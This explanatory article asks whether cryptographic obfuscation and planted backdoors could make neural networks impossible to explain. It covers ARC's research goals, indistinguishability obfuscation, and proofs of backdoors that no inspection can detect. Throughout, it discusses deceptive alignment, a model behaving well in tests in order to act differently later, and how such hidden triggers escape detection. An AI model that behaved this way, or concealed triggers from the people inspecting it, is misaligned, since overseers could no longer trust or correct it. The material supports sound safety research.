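# Can cryptographic obfuscation and planted backdoors make a neural network's behaviour impossible to explain?

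## What would it mean to explain everything a network does, and why might cryptography prevent it?

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs score well. The people who trained the network can run it on any input and read the result, but they usually cannot explain why the network produced that result or predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried.

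The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, hopes to find a method that takes any trained network and produces an explanation good enough for an algorithm to predict the network's behaviour, including behaviour too rare for anyone to have observed. Cryptography, the study of hiding information from opponents with large but limited computing power, gives reasons to doubt that such a method can exist. Under widely believed assumptions, cryptographers can write programs whose workings no feasible inspection can recover, and a network is a kind of program.

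### ARC and what it wants explanations for

Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) described it as a non-profit focused on intent alignment, which means training AI systems to be helpful and honest rather than to manipulate people. ARC incubated a separate project called ARC Evals, which is now METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Christiano was later technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. ARC lists five full-time researchers in its theoretical group, including Christiano.

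ARC wants explanations to provide, among other things, an estimate of the chance of a rare catastrophe. One can run the model on many inputs and count the disasters, but a million runs without one show only that the rate is probably not much above one in a million. Billions of people may use a model for years, so the rate may need to be far lower. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks at ARC, gives one in 10³⁰ as the sort of rate one might need to guarantee. Nobody can run 10³⁰ tests, each of which requires running the model and carefully judging whether the output was harmful. An analysis of the network's insides might be able to guarantee such a rate. Suppose it shows that disaster requires conditions A, B and C together, that each holds with probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and that the three are independent. Then the chance of disaster is below 10⁻³⁰.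 This argument depends heavily on independence, which is also the assumption a badly trained model could most easily violate.

Testing has a worse problem with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against it, since a deceptively aligned model would also behave well in them. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), therefore adopts the working rule that one should never assume a model's unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen. ARC calls an algorithm that follows this rule and predicts a model's average behaviour from its structure a mechanistic estimator. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an estimator, given suitable short advice, does at least as well as random sampling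 for the same computing time. Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

The remaining use is to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, written in late 2022, Christiano imagines a model that predicts what a camera will show and often predicts a smiling human face. It might predict a face because a person is standing in front of the camera, or because somebody has tampered with the camera so that it shows a picture of one. The footage would look the same. An algorithm with an explanation of why the model usually predicts a face could perhaps notice that one particular prediction came about by another route. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It is the least developed of ARC's aims. Winer writes in a post for ARC that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined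 mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold.

### What counts as an explanation

Most research on how neural networks work internally looks for mechanisms a person can understand. A well-known example is the induction head, a small mechanism inside language models. If the text contains AB and A appears again, the induction head makes B more likely as the next word. A researcher can describe this in a sentence, test it by experiment, and hope to find enough such mechanisms to explain the whole network.

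The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not require that a person understand its explanations, which are formal objects for an algorithm to read and use. Christiano's 2022 post for ARC gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, in whose output the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together. He suggests that an explanation of this one fact might take up to 175 billion numbers. No human could take that in, but it is small enough that a computer might search for the explanation and the model together, so that each step of training improves the network and updates the explanation. Christiano regards a human-comprehensible explanation as a significantly higher bar than any explanation at all, so ARC's goal is less demanding than that of interpretability researchers in this respect, but much more demanding in that ARC wants explanations of every important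 behaviour, found automatically.

Jacob Hilton, another researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers using formal proofs to explain networks in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). He starts from work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small network on a simple algorithmic task and then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy, while the shortest gave only the trivial bound of 0%. Between the two, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length. Hilton does not expect this approach to work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. Each interaction adds an error term,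 and the proof has to use the worst case for all of them.

So ARC allows a weaker kind of reasoning, which it calls a heuristic explanation. It assumes there is no structure until someone points some out, then revises its estimate. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will guess a tenth until a pattern turns up. Finding more structure can always overturn the conclusion. When ARC applied this approach to the same small network, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds did, though they carried no guarantee.

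Hilton also proposes a way of scoring explanations, which he illustrates with a small circuit, a diagram in which simple gates (AND, OR and NOT) combine inputs that are each TRUE or FALSE. His circuit has eight inputs, looks haphazard, and gives TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, each TRUE counts as one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits. An explanation reduces that surprise, but it also adds one bit to the total for each feature of the circuit that just happened to work out.

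| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs | 1 bit | about 106.25 bits | about 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 bits | about 91.17 bits | about 107.17 bits |
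| Also, wherever the top half has AND the bottom half has OR, and the reverse | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last line completes the explanation. The bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, because "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)". The final gate therefore always joins a statement to its own negation, so the result cannot be FALSE. In this case, the best explanation is also a proof. Hilton contrasts this with a circuit for a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input thoroughly. He would expect no explanation of that circuit to do better than treating the output as random.

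### Circuits, efficient algorithms and hard problems

With eight inputs, a laptop can try all 256 cases and show that the output is always TRUE, without any explanation of why. With 300 inputs, there are more cases than atoms in the observable universe. Finding the mirrored pattern would then be the practical way to learn this, so someone who wanted to hide that the output is always TRUE would try to hide the pattern.

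Computer scientists make the difference between 256 cases and 2³⁰⁰ cases precise by asking how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes the cube of the size needs a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power of the size would keep the same machine busy for about 40 trillion years. The definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, since an algorithm that takes the hundredth power of the size also runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to use. It also describes growth over ever larger problems, so a theorem about polynomial time does not strictly apply to any single network.

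Multiplication is easy to do but apparently hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two thousand-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but despite long effort by mathematicians, no known algorithm for an ordinary computer recovers the primes from their product in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. A proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers therefore assume that factoring is hard. A hardness assumption like this is a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem with more than a negligible chance of success. Such assumptions can fail. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently, so newer schemes rely on other problems.

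Results that build on hardness assumptions show that anyone who could efficiently do X could also efficiently factor large numbers, or solve some other problem widely believed to be hard. If X is "explain this network", then an efficient explainer could also be used to break codes, and most computer scientists would conclude that no such explainer exists.

Two tools built on these assumptions come up repeatedly. The first, a pseudorandom generator, is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. A generator that turns 128 random bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so its output is far from random, even though no efficient test can detect this.

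A pseudorandom generator is enough to make some circuits hard to explain. Suppose we choose a 256-bit string y and build a circuit that runs the generator on a 128-bit input and gives FALSE if the result equals y and TRUE otherwise. If y is truly random, almost certainly no input produces it, and the circuit always gives TRUE. If y came from the generator, the circuit gives FALSE on the seed that produced it. The two circuits differ only in y, which anyone can read from the circuit, but an efficient algorithm that could decide whether such a circuit ever gives FALSE would break the generator. The example doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that gives a good estimate of how often the circuit gives FALSE.

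A pseudorandom function (PRF) uses a secret key to extend the idea from one long string to an enormous table. Someone without the key who can choose inputs and see the outputs still cannot efficiently tell the function from one whose outputs were each set by separate coin tosses. A PRF can be built from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. The construction applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the next bit of the input to choose again, and continues through the last bit. A 128-bit key therefore fixes the output on all 2¹²⁸ inputs of 128 bits, far too many to write down.

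The guarantee protects the PRF only against people who lack the key. A program that computes the PRF usually contains the key, so anyone who reads the program could copy the key. To keep these readers from understanding the function, cryptographers need to hide the program's contents.

### The worry in three steps

Any program that runs for a limited time on inputs of a fixed length can be unrolled into a circuit of logic gates, and the circuit can be turned into a neural network, with only a polynomial increase in size. Networks commonly use the operation max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this is enough to imitate the gates. If TRUE is 1 and FALSE is 0, then "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). A network can also be turned into a circuit, because a computer evaluates it by switching gates.

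Programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that they compute the same thing but their workings are unreadable. The most important form here is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their iO-obfuscated versions apart. Most cryptographers believe that iO exists, as Winer notes in his post for the Alignment Research Center. He describes it as ensuring that an observer learns nothing beyond the program's input-output behaviour, which is somewhat stronger than the formal definition.

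Combining the two should produce some networks that cannot be explained efficiently. A program containing a secret can be obfuscated and then translated into weights, giving a network that behaves exactly as the program did. An algorithm that could efficiently explain every network from its weights would have to recover what the obfuscation hides.

None of this implies that ordinary training ever produces such a network. The possibility still matters to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), even if a practical engineer might ignore it, because ARC says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, adds that for heuristic explanations to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour must be explainable, so a single well-made counterexample would show that they don't always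 work.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Can every network be explained?" hides several questions, and cryptography bears on them differently.

- Does a short explanation of the behaviour exist at all?
- Can an efficient algorithm find the explanation from the finished weights?
- Can someone find it who saw the network being made?
- Can a defender catch a backdoor without having an explanation?

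Factoring illustrates the difference between an explanation existing and someone being able to find it. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. The two primes are a short explanation of why the product is not prime. Anyone who watched the multiplication already knows them, but as far as anyone knows, finding them from the product alone is infeasible. Fast tests can still show that a number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, so one can sometimes establish the fact without having the explanation.

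Obfuscation mainly threatens attempts to find an explanation from the finished weights. A short explanation can still exist, since the original program, the obfuscation procedure and its random bits would together account for the obfuscated version. ARC's proposed workaround relies on this difference between an explanation existing and being findable from the weights. Winer wants to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a set of training examples and is fully determined by the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed. It is less clear whether such a short description is useful, because getting the weights from it would require running the training again.

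Backdoors are the clearest form of the problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its output on certain inputs, called triggers, and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. The attacker who plants it knows the triggers, but the user does not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with training in the place of the attacker. In ARC's overview, a model free of backdoors corresponds to a model whose good behaviour continues outside its tests. Because the attacker and the defender are both well defined, one can prove theorems about who wins. A defender might win by explaining the model and reading off the triggers, but might also win more easily, for instance by comparing the model with others trained for the same task. In that case, a proof that explanation is infeasible would not settle who wins.

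## What does program obfuscation hide, and from whom?

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, trace program obfuscation to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography and imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable program into an incomprehensible one. For decades people discussed such a compiler without precisely defining what it should hide. Under the most natural definition, the rewritten program hides everything except its outputs, but no compiler can meet that definition for every program. Cryptographers have since learned to provide a weaker guarantee, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

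### The ideal of a sealed box

Suppose a company runs a program on its own server. Customers can send inputs and read outputs, but they never see the code. Cryptographers call this black-box access. An ideal obfuscator would let the company hand out the code and reveal no more than black-box access does. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2001, call this the virtual black box property. For circuits, they set three conditions on an obfuscator O:

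- The circuit O(C) computes the same function as C.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
- For every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) and answers with a single bit, there is an efficient algorithm S that knows only the size of C, can only run C on inputs of its choice, and answers 1 with almost the same probability. The difference |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S = 1]| has to be negligible, meaning smaller than one over any fixed power of the circuit's size once the circuit is large enough.

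Barak and colleagues let A output only a single bit. If A could output a long string, it could copy out the obfuscated program. S could not match that for a pseudorandom function, because nobody can write a program for such a function after seeing only some of its outputs. Limiting A to one bit makes the definition as easy as possible to satisfy, which makes their negative result stronger.

If such an obfuscator existed for all programs, it would also work for neural networks. Anyone who could answer a yes-or-no question by studying an obfuscated network's weights could then answer it about as well by only running the network.

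### Why no obfuscator reaches the ideal

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator has the virtual black box property for all programs. Their proof starts from two programs, C and D, that share two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. C outputs β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise. D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

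Someone with the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give the code of C to D. D runs C on α, gets β, and outputs 1. If we replace C with a program that outputs zeros on every input, D outputs 0, except in the very unlikely case that β is all zeros. So anyone with the code can tell the real C from the replacement by running D once.

Someone with only black-box access cannot do this. They would have to guess α to see C output anything but zeros, and to get a 1 from D they would have to guess a program that outputs β on α. With k = 128, a trillion guesses would find α with a probability of about one in 3 × 10²⁶. No obfuscator can remove this difference between having the code and having black-box access, because it must preserve C's behaviour, and D's output depends only on that behaviour.

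It is easy to put C and D into one program, with an extra input bit that chooses between them. But a circuit accepts inputs of only one fixed length, and the obfuscator might make C too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues therefore change D so that it gives out the bits of α in encrypted form, computes any logic gate on two encrypted bits, and checks whether a string of encrypted bits decrypts to β. A reader who has the code of C can use D to run C gate by gate on the encrypted bits of α, then submit the encrypted result for checking. The size of C no longer matters, and black-box access still doesn't reveal α.

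The encryption in this proof needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist. But Barak and colleagues show that an efficient obfuscator with the virtual black box property would provide a one-way function, so their proof rules out such obfuscators without any unproved assumption.

They also prove a stronger result, assuming one-way functions exist. There are programs whose entire source code anyone can efficiently recover from any equivalent program, although black-box access reveals almost nothing about it. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or only has to hide one bit. The same method yields pseudorandom functions whose key anyone can calculate from any program that computes them. If factoring is hard, there are counterexamples even among constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which output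 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits are closely related to shallow neural networks.

So a program's code can sometimes be useful for more than running it. Barak and colleagues also considered a formal version of the opposite view, modelled on Rice's theorem, the classical result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. In their version, reading a circuit cannot efficiently settle a question about its behaviour unless running it can too. They refuted a form of this in which the algorithm only has to be right about certain circuits, and left the original form open.

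This proof offers limited reassurance to anyone who wants to explain neural networks. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and its code is readable because they designed it that way. They give no method for reading other programs and suggest weaker kinds of obfuscation that their proof does not rule out.

### What iO guarantees instead

The most important of these is iO, which concerns programs that do the same thing in different ways. Jain and colleagues give the example of the formula (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶, which multiplies out to a sum of eight terms, starting with 32x¹⁵y. The two expressions always have the same value but compute it differently. Always publishing the multiplied-out version would hide which one we started from, but with many variables that version can be exponentially long. iO replaces this standard form with versions that differ from one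 another, but no efficient algorithm can tell which original a version came from.

Formally, an efficient randomised algorithm iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C and every input x, the circuit iO(C) outputs C(x), whatever random bits the obfuscator used.
- For any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function, and for every efficient algorithm D, the difference |Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible.

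Strictly, the second condition applies to two infinite sequences of increasingly large circuits, because "efficient" and "negligible" describe how quantities change as size increases. Even if D has full descriptions of C₀ and C₁, it cannot determine which one the obfuscator started from.

iO therefore hides every choice the programmer made that does not affect the outputs. For instance, a software company might want to put a hidden mark into a program, without changing what the program computes, in order to trace copies. Barak and colleagues show that iO would defeat even a weak form of such marking, because an obfuscated marked copy would look the same as an obfuscated unmarked one.

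An obfuscator with unlimited time could meet the second condition perfectly. Given C, it could search through all circuits of the same size and output the first, in alphabetical order, that computes the same function. It would then output the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size. This search is infeasible as far as anyone knows, but it would become feasible if P equalled NP, so iO could exist even if all other cryptography failed. For this reason, cryptographers usually combine iO with some other hard problem.

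The definition gives no guarantee about two programs that differ on even one input. Barak and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that iO is about as good as any other obfuscator. Suppose some other obfuscator, O′, hides the difference between C₁ and C₂. If iO is then applied to O′(C₁) and O′(C₂), no efficient reader can tell the results apart, since otherwise they could have applied iO to the outputs of O′ themselves and told those apart. But O′(C₁) computes the same function as C₁, so once C₁ is padded to the same size, iO makes the two look alike, and the same goes for C₂. So iO applied to the padded C₁ and C₂ hides the difference without O′.

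### What iO rests on

For a long time nobody knew how to build iO. Programmers obfuscated software by hand, but this worked poorly. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest for such methods received 97 obfuscated programs, and attackers broke all of them before it ended. Theorists proposed the first mathematical candidate for iO in 2013, and many others followed. Most were simply conjectured to be secure or relied on an assumption invented to prove their security, and several were repeatedly attacked and repaired.

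Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that is secure if certain well-studied problems are hard. They needed four assumptions, and later work reduced these to three:

- Learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations in them, modulo a large prime, after adding a random error to a small fraction of the equations. Without errors, school algebra would recover the secret. With them, no efficient algorithm can even tell the right-hand sides from random numbers.
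- A very simple pseudorandom generator. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the seed bits, yet a seed of n bits gives n¹⁺ᵗ bits of output for some constant t above zero.
- The decision linear assumption. This concerns groups, usually built from elliptic curves, in which raising an element g to a power is easy and working backwards is hard. Given gˣ, gʸ, gˣʳ and gʸˢ, no efficient algorithm can tell gʳ⁺ˢ from a random element.

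Cryptographers had used all three assumptions for other purposes and had tried to break them for years. However, the construction needs them in a strong form, in which any efficient attacker's advantage is far smaller than "negligible" alone would require.

A large quantum computer would break this construction in polynomial time, because it would break the third assumption. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) reviews the attempts to replace it. Most start from learning with errors (LWE), a relative of the first assumption in which every equation has a small error. Researchers believe LWE is hard for quantum computers too. The obfuscator encrypts the program so that anyone can compute encrypted outputs from it. It must also publish extra data, called a hint, that lets users read the outputs, and the designer has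 to assume that the hint reveals nothing else.

Attackers found weaknesses in all the recent assumptions of this kind, either in the structure of the hints or in what the hints reveal about the errors. Hsieh and colleagues found a counterexample to a version of an assumption called evasive LWE, a version that two teams had used to obfuscate programs with random-looking outputs. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* contains further attacks on both teams' assumptions, and one team then refined its assumption to avoid them. Huang, Hung and Yamada (2025) write in *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE* that the most general form of that version of evasive LWE is widely regarded as quite implausible.

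Hsieh and colleagues then propose a new assumption with hints that look random on their own and do not expose the errors in any obvious way. They examined the known attacks and found none that applies directly, but some of the assumption's predecessors failed soon after researchers proposed them. The long-term goal is to build iO from plain LWE, which they consider far off.

None of these attacks affects the construction from well-studied assumptions, which only a quantum computer is known to threaten. One secure form of iO is enough for the question of whether some networks resist explanation, and there is good evidence that one is secure against ordinary computers.

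### What it costs to run

Obfuscating a real neural network may not be practical. The definition of iO only requires polynomial running time, and the known constructions are very slow. In their 2022 survey, Jain and colleagues called their own construction quite complex and listed a version efficient enough to implement as an important open problem. In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, Halevi, Halevi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simplified form of an older candidate. To make it feasible, they gave up one of its protections against attack, and could then handle only programs that read each input bit once.

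The most visible recent effort comes from PSE, a research group connected with the Ethereum blockchain. In May 2025 PSE announced "the first signs of practical iO" for a design called Diamond iO, which relies on evasive LWE and another new assumption. But the notes to an interview with the designers on the podcast Zero Knowledge describe iO as "still far from being truly practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for 2026, sets a goal of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter.

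The roadmap describes that as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". If a program has 20 input bits, one can run it on all of its roughly one million inputs and publish a table of the outputs. The table is the same for every program that computes the function, so it hides the original program perfectly. With 64 input bits, the table would have about 18 billion billion rows. A language model reads far more than 64 bits of input and does billions of operations for each word, so obfuscating one with iO is far from practical for now. The threat to explanation is therefore theoretical, though iO's overhead is polynomial and may fall.

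### Hiding one input among 2¹²⁸

The pseudorandom generator from the previous section was enough to build a circuit whose rare behaviour nobody could confirm or rule out. But a reader could see the generator and the string y in the code, and so knew what to worry about. iO can hide these too, so that the circuit looks like one that does nothing.

G is that generator, which turns 128 bits into 256. T(y) is the same circuit as before with its outputs swapped, so on input x it outputs 1 if G(x) = y and 0 otherwise. Z is a program that outputs 0 on every input, padded with useless gates until it is as large as T(y).

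Suppose first that we choose y truly at random. The chance that any input produces y is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so T(y) almost certainly outputs 0 on every input, as Z does. The two programs then compute the same function and have the same size, so no efficient reader can tell iO(T(y)) from iO(Z).

Now suppose we choose a random seed s and set y = G(s) instead. The program T(G(s)) outputs 1 on the input s. If an efficient reader could notice this change after obfuscation, we could use the reader to break the generator. Given a 256-bit string that is either random or an output of G, we would build T with that string inside, obfuscate it, and show it to the reader. The reader's answer would let us distinguish random strings from outputs of G. By assumption no efficient algorithm can do this, so no efficient reader can notice the change. This argument requires the obfuscator to be efficient, since otherwise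 our attack on the generator would not be efficient either.

Together, these steps show that no efficient reader can tell iO(Z), which never outputs 1, from iO(T(G(s))), which outputs 1 on a hidden input. A reader's advantage is at most the advantage against iO, plus the advantage against G, plus 2⁻¹²⁸. The definition of iO doesn't guarantee this directly, because Z and T(G(s)) compute different functions. The proof connects them through T(y) for random y, which looks like T(G(s)) and behaves like Z.

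Testing does not help either. If s is the only input that gives 1, a machine trying a billion inputs a second for a billion years has about a one in ten trillion chance of finding it.

### What the reader cannot find and the maker already knows

Any efficient method that takes only the code must treat the two obfuscated programs alike, up to a negligible difference, so it cannot report that iO(Z) never outputs 1 and that iO(T(G(s))) sometimes does. It also cannot often produce a proof, in a form that a computer can check quickly, that iO(Z) never outputs 1, even though this is true. No valid proof of the same statement exists for iO(T(G(s))), because the statement is false for that program. If a method could often find a valid proof for iO(Z), we could tell the two programs apart by running the method and checking its proof.

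Yet whoever made the program has a short proof of what it computes. The obfuscator uses random bits r, and once these are fixed, its output for a program C is fully determined. Barak and colleagues write this output as O(C; r). The maker of iO(Z) can publish Z and r. Anyone can then run the obfuscator on Z with r, check that the result matches the code bit for bit, and conclude that the code computes the same function as Z, because iO never changes the function. For the other program, the maker can publish T(G(s)), the seed s and r. The seed shows that the program can output 1, and T(G(s)) and r show that it does so only on inputs x with G(x) = G(s).

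If the maker uses a pseudorandom generator to produce r from a second short seed, the whole explanation is just the original program and two 128-bit strings. The obfuscation stays secure, because a reader who learned more because r was not truly random would have broken the generator. Checking this record is feasible, since it takes one run of the obfuscator.

Barak and colleagues use this imbalance between maker and reader to derive a one-way function from an ideal obfuscator. They take a program that outputs a secret bit on one secret input and 0 everywhere else. The function's input is this program together with the obfuscator's random bits, and its output is the obfuscated code. Computing the output takes one run of the obfuscator, but recovering the input from it is infeasible, even though the code fully determines the secret bit. A reader with unlimited computing time could find the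 bit by trying every input. Obfuscation therefore hides the secret only from readers who have limited computing time and did not see the program being made, which is why the Alignment Research Center hopes to recover records of how a program was made by observing training.

This example would make a poor attack. Every ordinary output of T(G(s)) is 0, so a user who could not have predicted which input would produce a 1 can still notice it and refuse to act on it, without any explanation of the program. An attacker would do better with a program whose ordinary outputs look like random bits, since one flipped output would then look like any other. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues take this approach in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. They combine iO with a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key the attacker can alter so that it no longer reveals the output on one chosen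 input.

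## Can a backdoor be hidden from anyone who inspects the weights?

An obfuscated program can hide a trigger, but a network built around such a program would look nothing like the result of ordinary training, so a suspicious user could reject it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some training methods, an attacker can instead supply a backdoored model that looks honestly trained, even to a user who can read every weight.

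"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back, but it cannot try every possible application. The company may have kept a way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few unimportant digits in the application.

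### What the attacker has to achieve

The definition compares an honest training algorithm, Train, with the attacker's algorithm, Backdoor. Train returns a classifier h whose output is 1 or −1. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can efficiently turn any input x into a nearby trigger x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from Train's with more than a negligible advantage.

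The definition has two main versions, depending on what the tester can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it by choosing inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it even with the full description of the network, including all its weights.

Both versions concern static detection, which means deciding from the model alone whether it has a backdoor. Dynamic detection means deciding at run time whether a given input is a trigger. A defender at run time has one advantage over a static tester, because the attacker has to reveal a trigger to use it.

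### Testers who can only run the model

If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored classifier agrees with the original unless one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The backdoored classifier is therefore as accurate as the original, and no feasible amount of testing reveals a difference.

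Even someone who reads the code cannot find a trigger, but they may notice that the network contains a signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Dynamic detection would also succeed, because a defender who recognised the check could run it on each incoming input and catch every trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that this backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggers does not help someone make new ones. They left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable, and remarked that iO's guarantee is not strong enough by itself to achieve this.

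### Testers who also see the weights

The main white-box theorem concerns random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, a row of units between input and output. Each unit has a vector g of random numbers from a normal distribution and a random shift b. For an input x, it computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries of g and x. Training adjusts only the weight given to each cosine, leaving g and b fixed, and the sign of the weighted sum is the classification.

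The attacker runs this algorithm on the client's data and changes only the random numbers. The substituted vectors look normally distributed but share a regularity along one secret direction. Moving an input a certain distance in that direction flips the sign of every cosine, up to a tiny error, and so reverses the classification.

Distinguishing these vectors from truly normal ones is a form of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, a relative of the LWE problem behind the proposed quantum-resistant versions of iO. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. The theorem assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems has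 no efficient quantum algorithm that solves every case. Much of post-quantum cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

The proof turns a backdoor detector into an algorithm for CLWE:

1. Suppose an efficient detector can tell honest networks from backdoored ones by reading their weights.
2. Take a batch of vectors that are either truly normal or secretly regular, without knowing which.
3. Use them as the vectors g, and run the rest of the training algorithm as usual. If the vectors are normal, the result is exactly what an honest trainer would produce. If they are regular, it is exactly what the attacker would produce.
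4. Give the network to the detector. Its answer shows which kind of vectors they were.

These steps are all efficient and don't require the secret direction, so an efficient detector would give an efficient way to solve CLWE and, through it, the lattice problems. This holds for every efficient detector, known or unknown, even if the tester has the training data and the random numbers the attacker claims to have used.

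Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). The theorem assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. The problem is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

These theorems have several limits. They cover only networks with one hidden layer whose random vectors stay fixed during training, whereas engineers usually train every layer. The random Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy. The attacker makes every trigger by adding the same key to the input, so anyone who sees an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. The attacker can choose to alter only a few entries of the input, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem whose dimension is that same small number. For an input of fixed size, a less noticeable change means a weaker guarantee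 that the backdoor stays hidden.

### What inspection cannot guarantee

If these assumptions hold, no efficient static test is guaranteed to find every backdoor. A test may still catch careless attackers. Some existing tests look for statistical traces left by corrupted training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks that corrupt the data would often be detectable. But a clean result from such a test cannot rule out a backdoor of the random Fourier type.

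The same reasoning limits certificates of robustness. An adversarial input is one that has been altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Suppose a training algorithm always returns classifiers with no adversarial inputs. If that algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, it also has a backdoored version that returns classifiers in which every input has an adversarial neighbour, and no efficient test can tell the two kinds of classifier apart. An efficient certifier that approves the robust classifiers will therefore approve the backdoored ones almost as often. This holds for any certifier that only runs the model, because the signature theorem applies to every training algorithm. It holds for a certifier that reads the weights only if the training algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor.

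Clients have some defences besides inspecting the weights. The random Fourier attack tampers only with the random numbers, so the client could supply these numbers, or generate them jointly with the company, and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This defence also works better when the company provides only computing power than when it provides expertise and chooses the method.

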